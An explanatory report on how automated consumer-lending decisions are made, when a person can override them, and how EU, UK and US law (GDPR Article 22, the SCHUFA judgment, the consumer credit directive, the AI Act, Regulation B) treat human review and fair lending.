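# Human Final Say or Autonomous AI in Lending and Other Decisions Bound by Fairness Rules

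## How an automated lending decision is made and where a person can enter it

Lenders decide many consumer credit applications by computer. A statistical model uses what the lender knows about an applicant to produce a score for how likely she is to repay, and software declines the application if the score is below a cutoff. Lenders that decide this way must meet the same fairness requirements as those that rely on loan officers. They must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and they often have to give declined applicants reasons.

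People disagree about what part a human should play in these decisions. Some want a human final say, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person with the power to change it has approved it. Others would let the system decide and rely on outcome testing, which checks results across groups of applicants without examining how the system reached each decision. People also disagree about the models, since a person may struggle to overrule a calculation she cannot follow. The same disputes arise in hiring, child welfare and criminal justice. Lending makes a good main case because lenders have scored applicants for decades and know which borrowers repaid, although they never learn whether the applicants they declined would have.

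### From application to decision

Suppose a woman asks a lender for an unsecured personal loan of $9,000 over three years at 12% interest, or about $300 a month. She states her income, job and housing costs on a form. The lender buys a report on her debts from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders, and checks some of the facts itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells its examiners in its *Retail Lending* handbook (2021) that lower-risk banks routinely verify employer and income directly, while banks that take the customer's word face more uncertainty.

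The next step is to check whether the applicant can afford the loan. A common measure divides monthly debt payments by monthly income. The applicant earns $4,000 a month and already pays $700 on other debts, so the new loan would raise her payments to $1,000, or 25% of her income. The calculation involves some guesswork because credit reports do not always show a monthly payment. Most banks fill the gap with a rule, such as 1.5% to 2.5% of the balance. A card balance of $3,600 then counts as $54 to $90 a month. The OCC sets no maximum ratio and leaves each bank to write its own policy.

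The lender then calculates a score. In application scoring, the simplest kind, it gives points to facts about the applicant and adds them up. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is another American bank supervisor. Its manual chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), whose text dates from March 2007, lists typical facts: length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income. Suppose the invented lender gives this applicant 40 points for six years in her job, 15 for one year at her address, 20 for renting, 40 for her income, and only 10 for card use, because she seems to have used 90% of her credit limit. Her score is 125.

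A score alone only ranks people. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender needs an odds chart, which shows how many past borrowers at each score failed to repay. The lender must also keep checking the chart against its own loans. In an FDIC example, a bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank finds five in 20.

The cutoff is a business choice about how much loss to accept in return for more lending. If a repaid loan earns the lender a gain G and a default costs it a loss L, lending is profitable when p × L is less than (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability of default. This means p must be below G / (G + L). With a gain of $500 and a loss of $4,500, the limit is 500 / 5,000, or 10%. This lender makes money at one bad account in 20 and loses a good deal at five in 20, which is why an out-of-date chart matters. Real lenders also weigh marketing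 and service costs, and some set different cutoffs for different populations. The invented lender sets a single cutoff at 130.

Lenders apply policy rules alongside the score cutoff. A bankruptcy on the credit report, for instance, can count against an applicant separately from her score. Some banks also have a person review every applicant whose score falls within a set band around the cutoff. The OCC describes four possible results: automatic approval, automatic decline, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to decline. Recommendations generally go to a staff member, who underwrites the loan by hand. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, but secured loans usually get some manual review because the lender has to consider the collateral. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, which the OCC issued in July 2026, reprints this description, so it remains the OCC's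 account of ordinary practice.

The invented lender receives 10,000 applications a month. It approves 6,000 automatically, declines 3,000 automatically and refers 1,000, those with scores from 120 to 139, to its loan officers. Nobody reads the other 9,000 files before the decision takes effect. That proportion is realistic. Upstart, a company whose platform serves lenders, says that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart. That figure counts only loans made, so we can't tell from it how often a person reviewed an application that was declined.

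### What happens when the officer disagrees

The application from the woman with 125 points reaches a loan officer with a recommendation to decline. The officer reads her credit report and notices that her card company never reported a credit limit. When the limit is missing, the FDIC explains, a scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. Her highest balance was $4,000 and she now owes $3,600, so the model calculated that she was using 90% of her credit. Her card statement shows a limit of $10,000, which means she is using 36%. The lender's scorecard gives 30 points for that instead of 10, so her score should have been 145. The officer approves the loan.

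An override is a person's decision that departs from the system's. This one is a low-side override, because the officer approved someone below the cutoff. A high-side override declines someone above it, generally after damaging information has come to light. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), from the same 2007 manual, also sorts overrides by their reason:

- Informational overrides rest on facts that the scoring process left out, such as the true credit limit.
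- Policy overrides follow special rules that management has set for certain types of application.
- Intuitional overrides rest on judgment in place of the model.

The reason for an override matters for fairness because an informational override leaves a fact that a colleague or an examiner can check later, while an intuitional override may leave only an opinion. If a lender's officers have better hunches about some groups of applicants than about others, a reviewer will not be able to tell from the opinions on file.

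Bank supervisors have long been wary of overrides, though they see a use for them. The FDIC considers a well-designed model usually more reliable than subjective judgment, and it warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cutoff. It measures that volume with a low-side rate, the share of people below the cutoff who are approved, and a high-side rate, the share of people above the cutoff who are declined.

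These rates can mislead, as the invented lender shows. Suppose that all 3,000 automatic declines score below 130, that the 1,000 referred files split evenly on either side, and that officers approve 70 of the 500 lower files and decline 65 of the 500 higher ones. The low-side rate is 70 out of 3,500, or 2%, and the high-side rate is 65 out of 6,500, or 1%. These rates make it look as though officers rarely intervene, but they went against the recommendation in 135 of the 1,000 files they saw, or 13.5%. Using an override rate to judge whether human review is real therefore requires knowing how many files the reviewers saw.

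The argument for letting loan officers override a credit score rests largely on errors in credit reports, such as a missing credit limit. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, an older text, reports the argument that an applicant may have no chance to correct such an error before the lender decides. It also reports the opposing concern that subjective overrides and second reviews lose the objectivity that makes a score useful.

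### Four places for a person

A lender could require a person to approve every decision. Under this human final say, the invented lender's officers would have to sign off on the decisions for all 10,000 applications, ten times as many files as they handle now. Mortgage lending is the closest existing practice. The Boston Fed, in an older text, called "override" a misnomer there because the mortgage score was not designed to make the final decision. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. An officer who clicks through hundreds of files a day risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and her approval may add little.

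The invented lender's present arrangement costs less because officers handle only the referred cases, which the lender defines as scores from 120 to 139. This is a sensible use of their time if the hard cases lie near the cutoff, but data errors can occur at any score. If the same woman had been in her job for one year, she would have received 20 points for it instead of 40, and the missing credit limit would have left her at 105. The system would have declined her automatically, and no officer would have opened her file.

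Review on request is meant for people in that position. The system's decision takes effect, and a person reconsiders it if the applicant asks. A reviewer would find the missing limit and raise her score to 125, which is still too low for approval but high enough for her case to be referred to an officer, who can weigh the rest of the file. The cost to the lender depends on how many people ask. But she has to ask, and she has little reason to do so unless the notice of decline lists card use as a reason.

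Finally, a person can supervise the whole system, with power to stop it. She monitors overall results instead of deciding individual applications. She checks whether borrowers with lower scores fall behind more often (a simple test that the FDIC suggests to its examiners), how overridden loans perform, and how approval rates differ between groups. If something is wrong, she can move the cutoff, suspend automatic declines or withdraw the model. This oversight can catch problems that someone reviewing individual files would probably miss. For example, if a large card company stopped reporting credit limits, many of its customers would lose points in the same month. The supervisor would see approvals drop with no obvious cause, while a loan officer would see only a run of applicants who seemed to be overusing their cards. But monthly totals would not reveal an error in one applicant's credit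 report.

A lender can combine these arrangements, and the law in some places obliges it to offer at least one of them.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, two applicants might both score 125 and have a card with no reported limit. The officer calls the white applicant to ask for a statement, finds the true limit and approves the loan, but declines the Black applicant without calling. If race explains the difference, the lender has discriminated directly through the override, since the model gave both applicants the same score. Perspectives, a Federal Reserve publication, warned lenders that inconsistent overrides in either direction may amount to disparate treatment, and so may a subjective second review that lacks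 clear, consistently applied guidelines.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in American usage, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In July 2025, for example, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that the student loan company Earnest used a model that included the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from an applicant's college default on their loans. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bankers' trade publication, the model gave this rate a weighted subscore, and Black and Hispanic applicants were allegedly more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms. The case was settled, and no court tested the allegations.

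A lending model can disadvantage one racial group without any data on race. This can happen when an input is correlated with race and also affects the score. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups apply, and that 400 in the first group and 100 in the second went to colleges with high default rates. The model takes 20 points off for such a college, which pushes a quarter of those affected below the cutoff. The first group loses 100 loans and the second loses 25, although the deduction is the same for everyone who went to such a college. Removing the college variable would help, but a model that combines many other inputs, such as address and type of job, may partly reconstruct the same information.

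The hard part is deciding whether a lender is justified in using an input like a college's default rate, which may well predict whether its former students repay. A lender will say that this is reason enough to use it. A critic will reply that the applicant is being penalized for what her classmates did, and that the lender should have looked for an input that predicts about as well and does less harm. How much weight the law gives to each side varies by country and has shifted recently in the United States. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a federal rule, effective July 21, 2026, removes the "effects test" for credit from the main fair-lending regulation.

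The Earnest case also makes it hard to separate human judgment from automation. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office faulted the company for failing to guard against disparate outcomes in both its algorithmic and its judgmental underwriting. Its underwriters allegedly bypassed the models often, without clear standards or records, and favored applicants because of assumptions about what their careers or education would earn them. The office also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. If so, the models applied the officers' habits to applicants whom no officer ever saw. A policy rule can also cause trouble without any score. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) adds that a "Knockout Rule" automatically denied some applicants because of their immigration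 status.

### Models a person can follow and models she cannot

Whether an officer could notice an input like the college default rate depends partly on the kind of model. An interpretable model, such as a points scorecard, is one whose full calculation a person can follow. The officer sees five numbers, adds them, compares the total with 130 and can tell that the applicant was denied because she got only 10 points for card use. A black-box model, such as a large ensemble of decision trees, is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Each tree leads through a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above $3,000 a month? has the applicant missed more than two payments?) to a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees. With 500 trees of six questions each, a single score takes 3,000 answers, and the model contains up to 32,000 end values. A person could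 check any one step but could not keep the whole calculation in mind or say simply why the total came out as it did. Lenders therefore often add an after-the-fact explanation, a summary made by a second method of which inputs mattered to the output. It might list high card use first and a short time at the current address second. These reasons come from the second method's account of the model, and researchers dispute how far the officer can rely on them.

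Secrecy is a separate obstacle to understanding a score. The details of credit bureau scores are mostly confidential, and vendors sometimes refuse to share their formulas, as the FDIC noted in 2007. An officer who sees only the total from a vendor's simple scorecard can understand it no better than the output of a 500-tree model, though the vendor could fix that by sharing a page of numbers.

The remaining questions are when a person must be able to override a lending system's decision, and whether that requirement would rule out black-box models.

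## When European and British law requires that a person can override

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a lender in the European Union must either have a person take a real part in the decision or have a legal ground for automating it fully. A lender that relies on such a ground usually has to let the applicant ask for a person to intervene afterwards. The EU has since added rules for consumer credit and for artificial intelligence, while Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22.

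### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, its explanatory notes, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the invented lender operated in the EU, its 3,000 automatic declines a month would clearly be covered. Its 6,000 automatic approvals probably would be too, because each one leads to a contract, though few people object to an approval. Decisions on the 1,000 files that go to loan officers would be covered only if the officers' role were nominal.

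The article is worded as a right "not to be subject" to such a decision, which sounds like something the applicant has to claim. The Court of Justice of the EU read it more strictly in 2023, in a judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. On the Court's reading, Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, whether or not anybody objects. The lender therefore has to fit one of three exceptions before it switches the system on:

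- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Lenders naturally turn to the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, interpreted this word narrowly in its guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling. An automated decision is not necessary if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The guidelines give hiring as an example of where automated decisions may be necessary, since an employer with tens of thousands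 of applications for one post may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without first sifting them by machine.

The invented lender could make the same argument about its 10,000 applications a month. A critic would answer that it already employs officers who underwrite by hand and could hire more, which would be expensive but not impossible. The GDPR sets no figure for how much expense is enough. Consent is also awkward because it has to be freely given, so a lender that relies on it should generally offer anyone who refuses another route, such as a decision by an officer.

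A lender that uses the contract or consent exception must give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The applicant has to request this review. The woman who scored 105 points because her credit limit was missing could use it to send in her card statement. The GDPR generally gives the lender a month to tell her what it has done about her request, which may be too long for someone who needs the money now. If the lender relies on a national law instead, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to that law.

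### When a person's involvement counts

According to the Working Party's guidelines, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off each decision. If staff routinely apply the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. To take a decision outside the article, the person must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines give the example of a bank that looks at a borrower's credit score before it grants a mortgage, with meaningful human intervention before the decision takes effect. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when they assess the risks of their processing.

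On this test, giving a person the final say on every case can protect a lender less in law than referring a few cases to a person. Suppose the invented lender has two officers who each work 20 days a month. With 1,000 referred files a month, each officer handles 25 a day and has about 19 minutes for each. With all 10,000 applications, each would handle 250 a day and have less than two minutes for each, which isn't enough time to go through a credit report, a form and a card statement. A person would have signed every decision, but the lender would have a weak case that any of them was more than routine approval.

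The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the drivers said that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court put the burden on Uber to show that the reviewers mattered. It found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

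An override rate is useful evidence here, though neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set a minimum. The invented lender's officers went against the recommendation in 13.5% of the files they saw, so it would be hard to argue that they simply followed it. A rate near zero is more ambiguous, because officers may have good reasons to agree with a good model. The lender would then need other evidence, such as notes showing that officers looked for errors.

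### SCHUFA and the score that is already a decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau instead of calculating their own. The bureau can then say that it only supplies information, and the lender can say that a person made the decision and the score was only one consideration. The Court of Justice closed most of this loophole on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21.

SCHUFA gives lenders a score for the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the case, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. After the data protection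 authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, OQ sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the term can include the result of a calculation. Because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases, the Court concluded that the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

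The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could not get the information she is owed about the automated decision from the bureau, which would say it had decided nothing. She couldn't get it from the lender either, since the lender generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates its scores. (How detailed that information must be was the subject of the Court's later Dun & Bradstreet judgment.)

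It remains unclear how much weight a lender must give a bureau's score to rely on it "strongly". If a lender declines everyone below a certain bureau score, the bureau's calculation is clearly the decision. The invented lender calculates its own score, so it makes the decision itself and Article 22 applies to it directly. The harder case is a lender whose officers give the bureau's score a good deal of weight but sometimes lend against it, and the Court set no percentage for such cases. A bureau's legal position depends on how each customer uses its scores, which the bureau may not know.

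Under the judgment, if the bureau's score is the decision, the bureau owes the applicant human intervention when it relies on contract or consent. Its employee can add the missing $10,000 limit to her record and recalculate the score, but cannot lend her money.

### The consumer credit directive covers more than fully automated decisions

For consumer loans, the EU has since put the duty on the lender. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), whose national versions have applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18(8) of the directive doesn't require the decision to rest solely on such processing or to have legal or similarly significant effects.

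The right to human intervention in Article 18(8) has three parts. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can put her own point of view to the creditor. And she can request that the creditor review both the assessment and the decision on the loan. The difference in the trigger brings in several kinds of lender and applicant:

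- An applicant with 135 points goes to one of the invented lender's officers, who finds a recent missed payment and declines her. An officer with real influence took that decision, so Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 18(8) does, because the score was part of the check.
- A small lender has an officer decide every loan after reading the file, with a bureau score as one item in it. It may never have needed a procedure for contesting automated decisions, and now it does.
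- A shop's payment partner refuses to let a customer spread an €80 purchase over three instalments. She would struggle to show that this affects her as significantly as Article 22 requires. Under the directive she doesn't have to.
- A lender declines an applicant because of a bureau's score. The SCHUFA judgment puts the duties of Article 22 on the bureau, and the directive gives the applicant a review by the company that can actually make the loan.

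The third example depends on the directive's wider scope as well as its trigger. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the earlier directive generally covered credit between €200 and €75,000. The new one covers credit up to €100,000 with no lower limit, including many interest-free and buy-now-pay-later arrangements. It still excludes business loans and mortgages, so mortgage applicants mostly have to rely on Article 22.

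Read literally, "involves" could cover even more cases, because automated processing under the GDPR includes almost anything a computer does with personal data. If a loan officer types an applicant's income into a spreadsheet and finds that her debts would take 25% of it, the credit check has arguably involved automated processing. Regulators may prefer a narrower reading limited to scoring and similar tools. The rule is too new for the courts to have settled the point, so a cautious lender will offer a review to everyone it declines.

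Article 18(9) requires a creditor that rejects an application to tell the consumer without delay. Where applicable, the creditor must also tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. The notice therefore tells her that she can ask for a review, but it need not tell her that a missing credit limit lowered her score by 20 points. She has to request the explanation first, and then use it to ask for a review.

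Article 18(9) also refers to an assessment "based on" automated processing, while Article 18(8) uses "involves". A lender whose officers make the final decision might therefore argue that its rejection notices need not mention the right. The argument would gain the lender little, since Article 18(8) separately requires that consumers be told of the right.

The directive also limits a reviewer's power to override. Under Article 18(6), the creditor may lend only where the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who finds the true credit limit can correct the assessment and then approve the loan. A reviewer who only has a good feeling about the applicant cannot approve it unless she can point to something that changes the assessment. The rule therefore favours informational overrides over intuitional ones, at least for low-side overrides. Article 18(11),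 by contrast, limits automatic declines, since a creditor may not base the assessment exclusively on the consumer's credit history.

### How Germany and Ireland have applied the directive

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and Germany passed its law on 12 May 2026. According to Mittelstandcafe (2026), a German business site, the new § 30(6) of the Federal Data Protection Act lets a borrower demand human intervention, an understandable explanation of the logic and a review of the decision. In the site's paraphrase, the right arises when the credit check "rests on" automated processing, which sounds narrower than the directive's "involves". If the statute is narrower, German courts must still read it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

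Germany has added protections beyond the right of review that would help the woman with the missing limit. A lender that declines someone because of a bureau's information must name the database and the categories of data it consulted, so she would know where to look for the error. The new § 37a bans probability scores that use a person's age, sex, name, address data or payments into and out of a bank account, among other things. The person scored can also ask for the criteria and their weights.

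The reach of § 37a is uncertain. Mittelstandcafe advises each lender to check how far the section covers its in-house scorecards alongside Article 22 of the GDPR. The invented lender, which gives 15 points for a year at the same address, would have to find out whether that counts as address data.

German law no longer allows lenders to tie the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. Such pay would give staff a financial reason, unrelated to the applicant, to make low-side overrides.

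Ireland's statutory instrument, S.I. No. 571 of 2026, has applied from the same day in November. Legal 500 reports that consumers must be told of their rights where a lender uses automated processing and must be able, "in certain circumstances", to request human intervention. The Consumer Credit Act 1995 stays in force with changes, so Irish lenders have to read the two together. Shops that offer someone else's credit at the checkout may count as credit intermediaries.

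### The AI Act gives powers to the lender's own staff

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that somebody inside the lender can step in, whether or not an applicant complains. The GDPR and the credit directive, by contrast, give rights to the applicant.

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except systems for detecting fraud. A system that uses only rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act. A scorecard whose points a credit manager chose by hand may therefore fall outside the Act, while a model that learned its weights from past loans is much more likely to be covered.

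Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also have three practical powers:

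1. They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation.
2. They can disregard, override or reverse its output.
3. They can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

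For credit, the Act requires the provider to make overriding possible and the lender to appoint someone able to do it, but it does not require a person to have the final say on each application. At the invented lender, the person supervising the whole system would need the power to suspend automatic declines, and officers would need the power to disregard scores they knew to be wrong. An officer who can only accept the output or send the file back to the same model lacks the powers in Article 14.

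The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but lenders now have until 2 December 2027 to prepare their credit-scoring systems. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written during the negotiations, the Commission proposed a conditional delay, but the Council and Parliament both rejected it in favour of the fixed December 2027 date. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI changes to 29 June 2026. Mittelstandcafe identifies the amending act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and confirms the new date for creditworthiness systems.

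The delay does not affect the right of review under the credit directive. An applicant can still ask a lender for a human review, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require the lender's system to be built so that the reviewer can easily override it.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it presented as simplification. The article would have listed the conditions under which an organisation may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That would have settled the argument over the contract exception in the invented lender's favour, because having officers who could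 decide applications would no longer have been evidence against it. People would have kept the right to human intervention.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the plan to permit fully automated decisions under certain conditions. The Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, removed it, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's main safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

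The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise dated 21 May, amends Article 22 again and brings back part of the Commission's idea. It restores the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and repeats the right to human intervention. But under recital 38, the possibility of a human decision does not prevent the controller from automating it. A controller that can choose between several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. This would be nearly as useful to a lender as the Commission's version, because the lender would compare automated methods only with each other, not with a loan officer's decision.

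Article 22 does not seem to have divided the governments much after that. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note of 1 June, reports that they had converged on most of the GDPR provisions and that ambassadors were asked for guidance on trade secrets, cookie settings and incident reporting. The wider package stalled, however. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that approval of the text was taken off the ambassadors' agenda, which left the file to the Irish presidency that began in July. That presidency issued further texts on 3 September and 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*.

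The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarize what it would do to the definition of personal data, breach reporting and cookies. Neither mentions Article 22, and nor does the Society for Computers & Law. The May wording may have survived because nobody contested it, or it may have been removed. A lender that wants to rely on recital 38 should check the adopted text (ST 14756/2026).

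Parliament has not yet agreed a position, although its industry and civil liberties committees have a draft report. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the Austrian privacy group noyb, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members want to keep the present law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders aim to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Article 22 applies unchanged until then.

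The Omnibus matters less for consumer credit than the argument over it suggests. It would affect whether a lender may start with an automated decision, but even if the Commission got everything it asked for, a consumer whom the system declined could still demand a review under Article 18(8) of the credit directive. The change would matter more in areas without a similar directive, such as hiring.

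### Britain starts from permission

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The new articles remove the general prohibition on solely automated decisions, so a British lender may make them on any ordinary lawful basis, such as its legitimate interests, and no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. The older restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

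After a significant decision of this kind, the lender must still give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The woman with 105 points would therefore have much the same rights in Leeds as under Article 22 in Lyon, but the lender would have to justify different things beforehand.

The Act defines "solely", which the EU's text leaves to regulators and courts. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there was no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it with other factors and have the authority to go against it. The Act also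 lets ministers make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to stop token reviews from counting, or to accept rather thin ones as sufficient.

The British safeguards apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so they miss the people whom the credit directive added. For example, if a loan officer reads a score, reviews the file properly and declines the application, an applicant in Dublin can ask for an explanation and a second look, but one in Belfast has no such right under the new articles because a person took part in the decision. UK courts are also not bound by the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit, though they may take it into account, so it remains open there whether a credit bureau's score can itself be a decision.

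### Triggers, rights and dates

| Law | What triggers it | What it provides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a bureau's score on which a lender draws strongly | Prohibition unless an exception applies; human intervention, a hearing and a right to contest under the contract and consent exceptions | Applies since 25 May 2018; SCHUFA judgment 7 December 2023 |
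| Directive (EU) 2023/2225, Article 18(8) and (9) | A consumer credit check that involves automated processing | Explanation, a hearing and a review of the assessment and decision by the creditor; notice of the right | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system, including one for credit scoring | Power for the lender's staff to disregard, override or stop the system; duty to appoint competent overseers | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
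| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest; no general prohibition | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Digital Omnibus, change to GDPR Article 22 | Would ease the contract exception for solely automated decisions | Would keep the right to human intervention | Not law; Council position agreed 21 October 2026, Parliament's awaited |

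## What United States law asks of automated lenders

In the United States, a lender may decline an application by computer without offering the applicant a human decision. Federal law entitles the applicant to the reasons for the decline, but not to reconsideration by a person. It also gives lenders some reason to keep people out of the decision, because bank examiners treat staff discretion as a warning sign of discrimination. A few states have started to move toward human review, though their laws apply unevenly to lenders.

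### Reasons without a right to a person

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B implements the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the regulation since 2011. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a chapter of its examination manual, the regulation neither requires nor endorses any particular method of credit analysis. A lender can rely on an officer's opinion, a scorecard or both.

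The lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it declines her, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells her she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the regulation, falling below the cutoff is not a specific enough reason. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored.

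The official commentary to Regulation B accepts a simple way to choose the reasons given for a scorecard denial. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cutoff, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The woman whom the invented lender automatically declined with 105 points got 10 for card use, 20 for time in the job and 15 for time at her address. If people who barely passed averaged 27, 30 and 20, her notice would list card use first and length of employment second.

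This helps her more than the European rejection notice, which need not mention card use. She knows she uses little of her limit, so she has a reason to check her credit report. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the lender must tell her which bureau supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute the missing limit with the bureau, which generally has 30 days to investigate. The lender does not have to reopen her application, though some lenders voluntarily reconsider declined applications. She can also apply again once the bureau has corrected the record.

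A black-box model has no column of points to compare, a problem the CFPB has addressed in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defense. Under Circular 2023-03, a lender can't tick the nearest box on Regulation B's sample checklist of common reasons if the real reason is something else, or if the box is too vague to tell the applicant what counted against her. Whether an after-the-fact explanation can supply accurate reasons is a separate dispute.

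The circulars interpret the law and never had the force of a regulation. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether either circular is still current before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars, and the July 2026 manual still includes it.

### Sound systems and judgmental ones

Regulation B divides credit analysis into two kinds according to how well the lender has tested its method. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The lender must develop and validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Any other method is "judgmental", including a scorecard whose points a manager chose by intuition, even if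 a computer applies it to every applicant and no loan officer reviews the applications.

The distinction mainly affects the use of age. A statistically sound system may score age directly, as long as it does not assign a negative value to an elderly applicant's age. In a judgmental system, a lender may generally consider age only as evidence of something else, such as a planned drop in income at retirement, or to favor an elderly applicant. Regulation B doesn't require a person to take part in either kind of system.

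### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, a lender whose model passed these tests still had to consider liability for indirect discrimination, which Regulation B called the "effects test". In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies away from this theory of liability. The OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration removed it from their examination manuals between July and September 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

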